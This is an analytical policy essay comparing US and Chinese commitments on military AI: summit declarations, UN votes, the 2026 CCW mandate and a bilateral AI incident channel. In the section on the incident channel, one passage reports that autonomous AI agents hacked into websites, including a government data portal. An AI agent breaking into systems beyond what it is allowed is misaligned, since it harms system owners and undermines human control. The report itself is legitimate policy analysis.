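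The second explanation fits better with the Trump administration's other statements. Grantland and colleagues quote the complaint in its AI Action Plan that "too many" international efforts have promoted "burdensome" regulations or cultural agendas at odds with American values. Just Security reports that when the administration voted against a UN resolution on military AI in 2025, it warned of a "global governance regime" that would control American "warfighters". These objections apply less well to the REAIM summits, which are outside the UN and produce non-binding texts, but an administration with this attitude had little reason to make an exception for A Coruña. Poor relations with Europe, which delegates mentioned to Waldersee, would have made it even easier to refuse.

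In China's public statement at the summit, Li Chijiang, a senior arms control official at the foreign ministry, called for weapons that "always remain under human control", compliance with humanitarian law and support for the UN in "playing its due role". Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the ministry's account. Much of this matches the declaration that China declined to endorse. The references to the UN and to "broad consensus" suggest that China, too, may have objected to the forum, although the statement does not explicitly give this as its reason for declining.

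Other explanations come from Jin Liang, a reporter at the Beijing Daily, a Communist Party newspaper, whom Geopolitechs also summarises. On his account:

- The United States wanted to protect its existing advantage in military AI, avoid writing rules with China, and keep its position on autonomous weapons ambiguous.
- China found the principles vague and feared that they would entrench Western dominance. It was also catching up quickly and needed room to develop its own systems.
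- Both doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and expected the technology to change faster than the rules.

These are one journalist's inferences, not official reasons, and some fit the text badly. Jin writes that Washington refused "binding" rules, but the A Coruña text was voluntary. He argues that China found the principles too vague, which is hard to reconcile with its endorsement of the more general Hague text. He also claims that China needed to avoid constraints, but a vague text would have constrained it very little.

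His point about competition is more persuasive, and people on the other side of the debate also make it. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Waldersee that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries. The Netherlands still endorsed the text, and so did Ukraine, which was fighting a war and had more to lose than most from restrictions on its weapons. Fear of falling behind militarily therefore can't by itself explain the refusals. It may weigh more heavily on states competing for the lead than on those that have accepted they won't get it.

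*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes the United States and China as "abandoning" initiatives meant to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare. That is a fair description of their diplomacy, at least at REAIM, although their earlier endorsements still stand.

### What can outsiders learn about Chinese practice?

China can be judged only against the Hague text and its own public statements. It has promised to use military AI responsibly and within humanitarian law. Li added in A Coruña that China would not engage in an AI arms race and would "maintain policy transparency", while also advancing "military intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces.

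Grantland and colleagues collect several press reports about what China is building:

- Military engineers are training an AI system to coordinate swarms of drones and four-legged ground robots called "robot wolves", with dozens of machines in each attack.
- In early 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, revealed an autonomous combat vehicle that runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.
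- A research team with military funding announced that its system for designing warships' electrical layouts was fully accurate and "ready for engineering applications".

None of these contradicts the Hague text. A state can develop an autonomous vehicle and use it lawfully, and the warship system is an engineering tool. The drone swarms raise the most serious questions, because one person may not be able to supervise dozens of machines closely during an attack. Whether that would be unlawful depends on details such as what the machines may target, where they operate and whether a commander can call them off. Press reports about a training programme or a new vehicle seldom include such details.

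It is also unclear how much of this equipment Chinese forces have. Grantland and colleagues quote a 2020 Brookings report by Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, who wrote that outsiders could not assess "with high confidence" whether China had fielded more autonomous weapons. Her assessment may be out of date, since it predates the Norinco vehicle. The students themselves think the systems have still not been used in combat. If so, China has had few occasions to break a promise about how it uses AI in war, and its lack of known violations is very weak evidence that it keeps such promises.

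The promise to avoid an arms race is even harder to judge, because each side can claim that it is only keeping up with the other. China could describe its drone programme as a response to American weapons, and the Pentagon describes its own strategy partly as a response to China.

Secrecy limits the evidence on both countries, but more so on China. Critics can examine the Pentagon's announced strategy, the declaration's ten public measures, and an American company's open argument with the government over how the government might use a model. A Chinese supplier would be much less likely to disagree with the military in public, so a similar dispute in China could easily remain unknown. Counting known controversies would therefore make the United States look less responsible because it is more open.

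China could reduce this difficulty by publishing the rules its forces use to decide who reviews an autonomous weapon, what tests it must pass and who may switch it off. It could do this without revealing how any weapon works. Publishing the rules would be a modest way to act on Li's promise of transparency, and would let outsiders compare China's standard with the American one.

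## How have the two states voted on AI at the United Nations?

The United States voted for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI until the end of 2024, and has voted against them since 2025. China's votes have changed much less. It has abstained on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and it probably supported the 2025 resolution on military AI that the United States opposed. Changes of position are easy to date because the UN votes on the same subjects each autumn and the votes are public, unlike the two countries' military practice.

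Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Governments discuss them at the UN General Assembly in New York and under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva. The Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, votes on each draft resolution before the full Assembly does, and no country has a veto. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

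### What a vote commits a state to

A UN General Assembly resolution usually includes provisions on the UN's own work, which take effect when the resolution passes. In the 2025 draft on autonomous weapons, for example, the Assembly "decides" to put the subject on the agenda for its next session. Provisions addressed to governments are only recommendations, however strongly they are worded. This applies to the same draft, in which the Assembly "calls upon" governments to act, and to a 2025 resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, in which it "demanded" human control.

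A government can vote yes one year and no the next without breaking an obligation, because each resolution is a separate text and supporting one does not commit it to supporting the next, even if the wording is almost identical. A reversed vote shows that the government has changed its position, but it is closer to declining to make a new promise than to breaking one.

The votes are weak evidence of customary law. Lawyers sometimes cite large, repeated majorities as such evidence, but these resolutions mostly call for more talks, and several of the countries with the most advanced weapons have opposed them or abstained.

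### The votes from 2023 to 2026

| Subject | Vote | For–against–abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, November 2023 | 164–5–8 | For | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons | General Assembly, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | For | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons | General Assembly, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, October 2026 | 163–5–9 | Against | Abstained |
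| Military AI | General Assembly, December 2024 | 159–2–5 | For | Uncertain |
| Military AI | General Assembly, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | Probably for |
| AI in nuclear command | General Assembly, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Probably abstained |

Vote counts differ between the committee and the full Assembly, partly because delegations miss votes. In committee, 161 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), and 156 voted for one in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Both figures rose when the full Assembly voted.

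Three of the entries for China need explaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists every state that voted against the 2025 military AI text or abstained. China is not listed, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. For the nuclear text, the same page lists only the nine opponents, and China is not among them. RSIS reported that every nuclear-armed state opposed that text or abstained, so if RSIS is right, China abstained. For the 2024 vote on military AI, the catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) gives only the totals, so it does not show how China voted.

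### When did Washington change sides on autonomous weapons?

The United States had reservations even when it voted yes. In November 2023, its delegate told the First Committee that her country supported a new resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, although parts of the text could be better. She also said it opposed any parallel process that would undermine "the centrality" of the group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Most of the resolution concerned gathering governments' views for a report by the secretary-general.

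The United States voted yes again in December 2024, the month before Trump returned to office. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no. A year later the United States joined them in voting no, along with Israel and Burundi.

The 2025 text calls on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". When the First Committee voted on this paragraph separately, five states opposed it and 13 abstained, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), compiled by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. No other paragraph had as many votes against.

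Two weeks before the committee voted, American diplomats said in the United States' *Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2025) that the CCW's expert group was "the best forum" for work on these weapons. They wanted the group to advance "shared understandings" of how to develop and use the weapons responsibly, and asked more countries to endorse a set of draft articles that 11 other states had already endorsed. This suggests that the United States objected to moving toward treaty negotiations.

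The choice of forum is a less convincing reason. Washington preferred the CCW under both presidents, so that preference can't explain why its vote changed. The paragraph on negotiations was also about work inside the CCW. A defender of the American vote could point out that the 2024 resolution had led to separate consultations in New York in May 2025, and that the new text kept the subject on the Assembly's agenda. But the Biden administration had also worried about a rival process, and it voted yes anyway.

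Russia made the objection about negotiations most fully. Its delegate complained, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025), that the sponsors were trying to rewrite the experts' mandate and settle the outcome of their work in advance. He also argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that such weapons can make fewer errors than a human operator. The United States voted the same way as Russia, but this is not evidence that the two countries coordinated or that the United States accepted all of Russia's reasons.

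The United States also changed its position on other issues in the same session, as Bjertén and Varella (2025) describe in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. It voted against a text on preventing an arms race in outer space, which members had adopted without a vote since 2020. It was also the only country to oppose a resolution on the nuclear test-ban treaty, as it had last done in 2020, during Trump's first term. The change of administration therefore explains the timing better than anything that happened in AI that year, but it does not show why this administration objects to these particular texts.

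Several other sceptics moved in the opposite direction. India voted against the autonomous weapons text in 2023, abstained in 2024 and voted for it in 2025. In its explanation, India (2025) thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns but still said the CCW was the right forum. Ukraine, Romania and the three Baltic states abstained in 2024, and a year later none of them voted against the text or abstained. The sponsors were evidently willing to negotiate wording, so the United States could probably have obtained changes if it had wanted a text it could support.

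On 29 October 2026, the First Committee approved a more demanding resolution that explicitly urged states to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. It still received 163 votes in favour. The Mexican newspaper Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

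### What do China's abstentions mean?

China abstained in 2023 on a text that asked for little and in 2026 on one that called for negotiations, so it is hard to tell from its votes what it would accept. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China is deliberately ambiguous. It says it favours a legally binding instrument, but only once "the conditions have matured".

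That condition makes it almost impossible to test whether China's position is sincere. China can express support for a treaty in principle, abstain on each resolution that might lead to one, and say that the time has not yet come. It could be sincere, since governments still disagree about which weapons count as autonomous, and a state might reasonably want a shared definition before it negotiates. But abstaining also lets China keep developing these weapons without joining Russia and the United States in openly opposing rules. Human Rights Watch notes that many states that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained have invested heavily in AI for weapons.

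China's abstention was also somewhat inconsistent with its calls in A Coruña for human control of weapons and a proper role for the UN, since a government that wanted both could have voted for a UN text that encouraged further discussion.

### The vote on military AI

Besides autonomous weapons, military AI includes software that advises commanders and systems that support patrols against pirates. The General Assembly first took up this broader subject in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The United States voted for the 2024 resolution and against its successor in 2025, according to Klare (2025), *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

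The main addition in the 2025 resolution was a three-day informal meeting in Geneva in 2026 for governments to exchange views. The Netherlands and South Korea, which sponsored both resolutions, presented this as a cautious step. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the Dutch delegate described a gradual approach that would respect each country's pace and said, "We do not presume a fixed endpoint."

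The American delegation treated the resolution as a first step toward UN control of AI. In its *Explanation of vote*, it promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and claimed that trying to determine the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It had called such efforts "counterproductive" in an earlier speech to the committee, the *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025).

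This is a badly exaggerated description of the resolution. A three-day meeting can't control anyone's technology, and the sponsors hadn't asked for a treaty. The American argument is stronger as a prediction, because international rules often begin with informal discussion, and a process with no fixed endpoint could lead to binding limits. But by voting no, the United States opposed the discussion itself, even though it would still have been free to reject those limits when someone proposed them.

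The delegation said it welcomed engagement with other nations on military AI "outside the UN". But three months later the United States declined the A Coruña text too, so the UN setting can explain only part of its opposition.

Russia opposed the same resolution for almost the opposite reason. Its delegate complained that the text promoted an exclusively Western approach based on "responsible use". The United States, which voted against the resolution, had made that idea central to the declaration it wrote in 2023. Iran, which abstained, also disliked the phrase and warned against letting a few countries monopolise the technology.

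China's apparent support is the clearest case in these votes of China accepting an AI text that the United States rejected. But China would give up little by accepting a meeting. The resolution did not require China to disclose its weapons or stop building any of them, and most countries had voted for it.

### AI and nuclear command

Mexico proposed the resolution on nuclear weapons. Klare describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in the systems that control these weapons. One concern is that false or corrupted data could cause errors in such a system and push leaders into launching weapons by mistake. In the resolution, the Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

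The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea, all of which have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to have them, voted no. So did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. This is the only resolution in the table on which Britain openly sided with the United States against the majority.

The UN text was broader than the promises Washington and London had already made. Both had endorsed the REAIM text of September 2024, which promised human control over nuclear weapons, and Biden had agreed with Xi that November that humans should control the decision to use them. The UN text's demand also covers the communications and warning systems around that decision, and the text ties the subject to nuclear disarmament. A government could object to those additions and still believe that only a person should order a launch, so these votes don't necessarily contradict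 the earlier promises.

Britain's vote supports this explanation, because Britain had not joined the American campaign against AI discussions at the UN. The United States, Britain and France also jointly requested votes on several other nuclear resolutions in that session, including one on reducing nuclear danger. They probably opposed this text mainly because it was a nuclear resolution. If so, the American vote on it is weaker evidence of Washington's attitude to AI than the vote on military AI.

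Similarly, Xi had accepted the principle in a meeting with an American president, but China apparently would not vote for it in a broader resolution. Both states have been more willing to promise human control in general terms than to let the Assembly define what it involves.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to review the convention. Less than three weeks earlier, 163 states in the First Committee had called for negotiations. Their call did not legally bind the Geneva meeting, where one objection would be enough to block negotiations.

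Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. They had a lot of support. In September, Brazil had spoken for 47 states in calling for binding rules, and Algeria had done the same for the African countries. In October, 50 countries, including France, called human control over the use of force urgent.

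The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wanted a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and to restrict all others. A state could still use some autonomous systems, for example against incoming missiles, if it kept to the restrictions.

In early October, the United States had made a competing proposal for a five-year process that would produce a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaign groups wanted to finish within a year. The American proposal allowed for talks, but it would have ruled out a treaty from the start and delayed even a voluntary text until about 2031.

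The parties agreed on a compromise after negotiating past 4 a.m. According to the Turkish broadcaster A News, the expert group has two years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, possibly as a new protocol to the convention. The compromise did not include the five years or the advance decision against binding rules that the United States wanted, or the mandate to negotiate a treaty that the seven countries wanted.

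| | Time allowed | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC and campaign groups | One year | Binding |
| American proposal | Five years | Non-binding |
| Agreed mandate | Two years | Open, for the experts to recommend |

Opinions of the result differ widely. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark, the physicist and machine-learning researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained to WAMC that states had agreed only to keep talking for a 14th year. His criticism is a little harsh, because the experts, who had been working on the elements of an instrument, must now produce one. But the same consensus rule applies in 2028, so any state can block the draft then.

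### Who blocked a binding mandate?

Reports from Geneva differ on which states are to blame. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) and Africanews name the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. WAMC quotes activists who accuse both Russia and the United States, but adds that advocacy groups blame Russia for most of the obstruction over the years.

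Russia did more to disrupt the meeting. Its procedural objections forced several formal sessions to be cancelled. Before the conference, Excélsior had described Russia's procedural campaign as an effort to stop the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine there. The disputes also kept the parties from reviewing how well states were carrying out the convention, which Nakamitsu called "very unfortunate". But fighting over procedure is different from resisting a treaty on autonomous weapons, and some of this disruption would have happened whatever the United States had proposed.

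Either country's opposition would have been enough to block a mandate in Geneva to negotiate the treaty. Russia told the First Committee in 2023 that it opposed any legally binding instrument, so American support for negotiations would probably not have produced a mandate. If Russia had supported negotiations, the United States would still have objected. Their positions differed in that the United States offered to develop a voluntary text, while Russia had argued that existing law needed no adaptation.

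None of these reports names China as a country that blocked the mandate. That is weak evidence that China supports a treaty, because it had no need to object while others did. If the United States and Russia dropped their objections in 2028, China would have to say whether conditions had matured.

The compromise needed consensus, and neither power blocked it. Both therefore accepted a process with a deadline, which makes this one of the easier commitments to check. A state would act against it by refusing to take part in the experts' work or by preventing them from discussing the instrument's legal status. Arguing in 2028 for a non-binding text would be consistent with the mandate, because the parties left open whether the text would be binding.

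Campaign groups have suggested moving the negotiations to the General Assembly, where a majority could start them and no single country could block them. This might well produce a binding treaty, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the five that voted no in October would have little reason to join. The CCW gives the major military powers a veto over the text, while a treaty from the Assembly could be stricter but leave most of the advanced autonomous weapons outside its rules. This helps explain the American preference for the CCW.

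### Civilian AI

The second Trump administration has been hostile to AI discussions at the UN, a sharp break from its predecessor's approach. In March 2024, the United States led the drafting of a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote. According to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), more than 120 other countries co-sponsored or backed it. The resolution dealt with sustainable development and with human rights in the design and use of AI.

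The United States chose the General Assembly to set out shared principles for AI in 2024. About 20 months later, it told the First Committee that trying to determine the future of AI at the UN would violate sovereignty. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because the 2024 resolution only made recommendations about civilian systems. But the military text that the United States opposed in 2025 was no more binding, so an objection to UN "control" would apply equally to the resolution it had sponsored.

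The United States was also among the UN members that agreed later in 2024, under President Biden, to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When Kratsios attacked the Dialogue in New Delhi, the United States was therefore opposing a body it had agreed to create. However, it had not promised to defend or fund the Dialogue, and it still sent officials to a 2026 UN meeting on AI whose purpose it rejected.

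China reaffirmed its support for both bodies by endorsing the Paris declaration. Its support has been consistent, but it requires little of China because neither body limits what a state can build. For the same reason, the American objection seems to be based more on principle or domestic politics than on any burden the bodies would impose.

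## What have Washington and Beijing promised each other about AI?

The United States and China have agreed with each other to hold official talks on AI's risks, to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported a fourth promise, saying that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in all major military operations. None of these promises is a treaty. Both governments published the terms of the talks and the channel, but the evidence for the fourth promise is Bessent's television interview.

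### The first talks and the long gap after them

Fudan University traces the official dialogue on AI to a meeting between Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held their first talks in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and saw the talks mainly as a way to manage specific risks. China seemed to see them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. If so, China got part of what it wanted just by attending, while the United States needed the talks to produce results.

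After Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing in late August 2024, the Chinese press release indicated that a second round of AI talks would follow, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). That round apparently had not taken place when Biden left office less than five months later. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the next talks as the first on AI between the two governments under Trump, so about 28 months passed between rounds.

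The plan for a second round of talks had lapsed, though it is hard to say who was at fault. Biden's officials had little time left in office, and Trump's inherited a plan they had not made. The lapse is still discouraging, because a meeting is one of the least demanding things one government can promise another.

Unofficial contacts continued in the meantime. *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, describes a meeting of more than 30 Chinese and American participants in Dubai in November 2025. They discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers, worked through scenarios and compared what each side meant by "loss of control". The meeting was useful preparation for official talks, but it committed neither government to anything.

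Trump and Xi revived the official dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Specialists were cautious. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published at Stanford University, calls the promise of the summit's new channels "uncertain". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the summit and finds that both claimed stability but meant different things by it, a result she calls "a mutually useful ambiguity".

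### Has the nuclear statement survived?

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, presents this agreement as the forerunner of the understanding Bessent described two years later.

The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the software that might inform it. A president who ordered a strike because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles would not have broken the promise, because a human would still have made the decision.

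A statement by two presidents creates no legal duty, so the Trump administration could have dropped it without telling anyone. The best evidence that the principle has survived is Bessent's remark to CNBC that "no major military operation", which would include a nuclear strike, should begin without a human being involved, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. However, he was describing a broader rule in an interview and did not mention the 2024 statement in the remarks that Reuters reported, so this is weaker evidence than an explicit reaffirmation would be.

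In December 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. The resolution went further than the two presidents had promised, so the vote does not contradict their statement.

The statement's survival is little evidence of whether either state keeps difficult promises. It is hard to imagine Trump or Xi wanting to let software start a nuclear war, and both would probably have refused to allow it without any promise. The two states may well have chosen to make this promise because it matched what they already intended to do.

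### Two accounts of the September agreement

The dialogue resumed as part of trade negotiations. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during economic talks in New York on 20 September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and as it ended the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts.

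| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
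| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two texts are so similar, apart from the name of the technology, that officials probably negotiated them together. This makes the September agreement the firmest bilateral promise on AI, since neither government can easily deny having made it.

The name caused some confusion because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". Researchers usually reserve "super intelligence" for AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every field, but the White House uses it for AI in general, so the two texts presumably cover the same systems.

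Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese text, however, used "AI" throughout. China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, but China neither confirmed nor denied this.

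If Xi did agree to change the term, his government ignored the agreement within a day. More likely, he was being polite and Trump's officials recorded this as consent. The name matters little, but the episode is a reason for caution when only one side reports what the two leaders agreed.

Before the summit, Trump made another doubtful claim about China's views. He wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also," according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). But a few days after the summit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for the UN to have a central role in governing AI and presented the talks with Washington as a step toward global governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump had agreed to the talks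 despite opposing global governance, and his administration had already rejected a central role for the UN.

### What the incident channel leaves open

News reports have compared the new channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Like that hotline, it is meant to help each government find out whether an alarming event was an accident. This is harder with AI because the system involved may belong to a private company, and the government of the country where it runs may learn what it has done only after others do.

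The published terms do not define an incident. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, suggested to AFP that it could mean a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI, or a market crash. He also asked who would be at each end of the line, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what notice each side would have to give the other.

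According to the same AFP report, OpenAI had admitted that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked what would happen if such agents reached sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. He thought a hotline was a step in the right direction, but could not see how one government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

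If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese port's network during a test, it is unclear whether the United States would have to report it, how quickly, or whether it would have to name the company. It is also unclear what China could request after an alert, such as the agents' logs or proof that someone had shut them down. Without that kind of evidence, whether China believed an American message that the break-in was accidental would depend largely on how much it already trusted the United States.

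As written, the promise only requires the two governments to establish a channel, so they could keep it without ever using the channel. A duty to report certain incidents within a set time would require much more, and a government could break it by failing to report.

It isn't clear how far the work had progressed by the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way to notify each other about incidents. That is weaker than the September promise to establish a channel, although the wording may only be a loose paraphrase.

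The two countries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The published terms do not specify which channel would handle an incident involving a military AI system. In a dangerous incident, it is likely that nobody will know at first whether the system was military or civilian, so officials would need to decide in advance which channel to use.

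### Did the dialogue meet in November?

China's Commerce Ministry set the clearest deadline, announcing that He and Bessent would lead the next session before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry counted the September discussion as the first session. Some reports called the November session the inaugural one, but both governments' texts refer to the "next" exchange, which fits the ministry's count.

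Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and discussed AI among other subjects. Earlier that month, Bessent had raised expectations of much more than an exchange of views. According to The Straits Times, he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

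China's published account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a session between He and Bessent or any exchange on testing. The two sides may still have met the ministry's deadline, since it was 11 days away and the two men could have talked without their presidents. Either government could also claim that the leaders' conversation, which lasted about an hour in total, was the promised "exchange". The September texts did not specify who had to attend or what they had to discuss, so even the one AI promise with a date is hard to check strictly.

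A delay of a few weeks would matter much less than the earlier gap of more than two years. A more serious weakness is that the dialogue is part of the trade talks. In 2024, national security and diplomatic officials led the American side, but now Bessent and He negotiate about both AI and tariffs. This has advantages, since they meet often and have direct access to their presidents. But if the trade talks broke down, the AI dialogue would probably stop too. Either side could also be tempted to trade a promise on AI safety for a concession on something else.

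### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding contains two different rules. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, he first described humans as "always" involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then limited this to "major military actions", and later in the interview to the launch of a major operation.

Suppose a general orders an attack by several hundred drones, which then choose their own targets. The attack satisfies the narrow rule because a human was involved in launching it, but it would probably breach the broad rule because software made hundreds of decisions about whom to kill. Centrum.cz raises the same problem of whether approving a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike.

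The narrow rule is almost impossible to break, since no government is likely to let software start a war without any person involved. The broad rule would restrict weapons that both countries are developing. Bessent used the narrow version when he stressed that both sides had agreed, so it is probably the more reliable guide to what the presidents accepted.

Chinese sources give a different account. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by People's Daily, Xi wants the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions. It presents the statement as Xi's own view, not as an agreement, although it records elsewhere that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

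Bessent may still be right, since leaders discuss more than their governments publish and China may prefer not to advertise limits on its armed forces. But the American government broadcaster VOA reported that the understanding was not in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Bessent runs the Treasury, so American military practice would change only if Trump or the Pentagon issued an order.

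Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. Liao also said there were few concrete scenarios for how AI errors might start or prolong a war, and he wanted governments to develop such scenarios before a disaster forced them to.

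### Trump's speech and the chip restrictions

At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called it "almost completely good", but added that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches.

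Trump objected mainly to international regulation that would restrict the industry, and the Shenzhen understanding does not limit what American companies may build or sell, although a rule on human control of military AI is literally a way "to control" AI. The understanding is also consistent with what American diplomats told the UN in 2025, that they welcomed discussion of military AI outside the UN. Because the United States later refused the A Coruña text, its talks with China are better evidence that the diplomats' statement was sincere, at least for agreements with a single rival.

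On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. American rules already limited direct sales to China, but Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The new measures aimed to close that loophole. China threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times.

The chip restrictions did not break any of the promises described here, because the published terms of the AI dialogue and the channel do not cover chips. The timing was still provocative, but Xi did not cancel the meeting or refuse to discuss AI, and the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention the restrictions. Bessent also treated the two subjects separately. He insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", while arguing that American companies needed to keep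 their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Both governments seem willing to discuss safety while competing in AI. That makes the talks more durable than they might appear, but it also suggests that neither expects the talks to limit the competition. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Can each side hold the other to its word?

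Two states can arguably keep a deal more easily than sixty can. If one of sixty endorsers ignores a declaration, no other government suffers much or has a strong reason to respond. In a deal between two, the injured side knows who broke it and can withdraw its own concessions.

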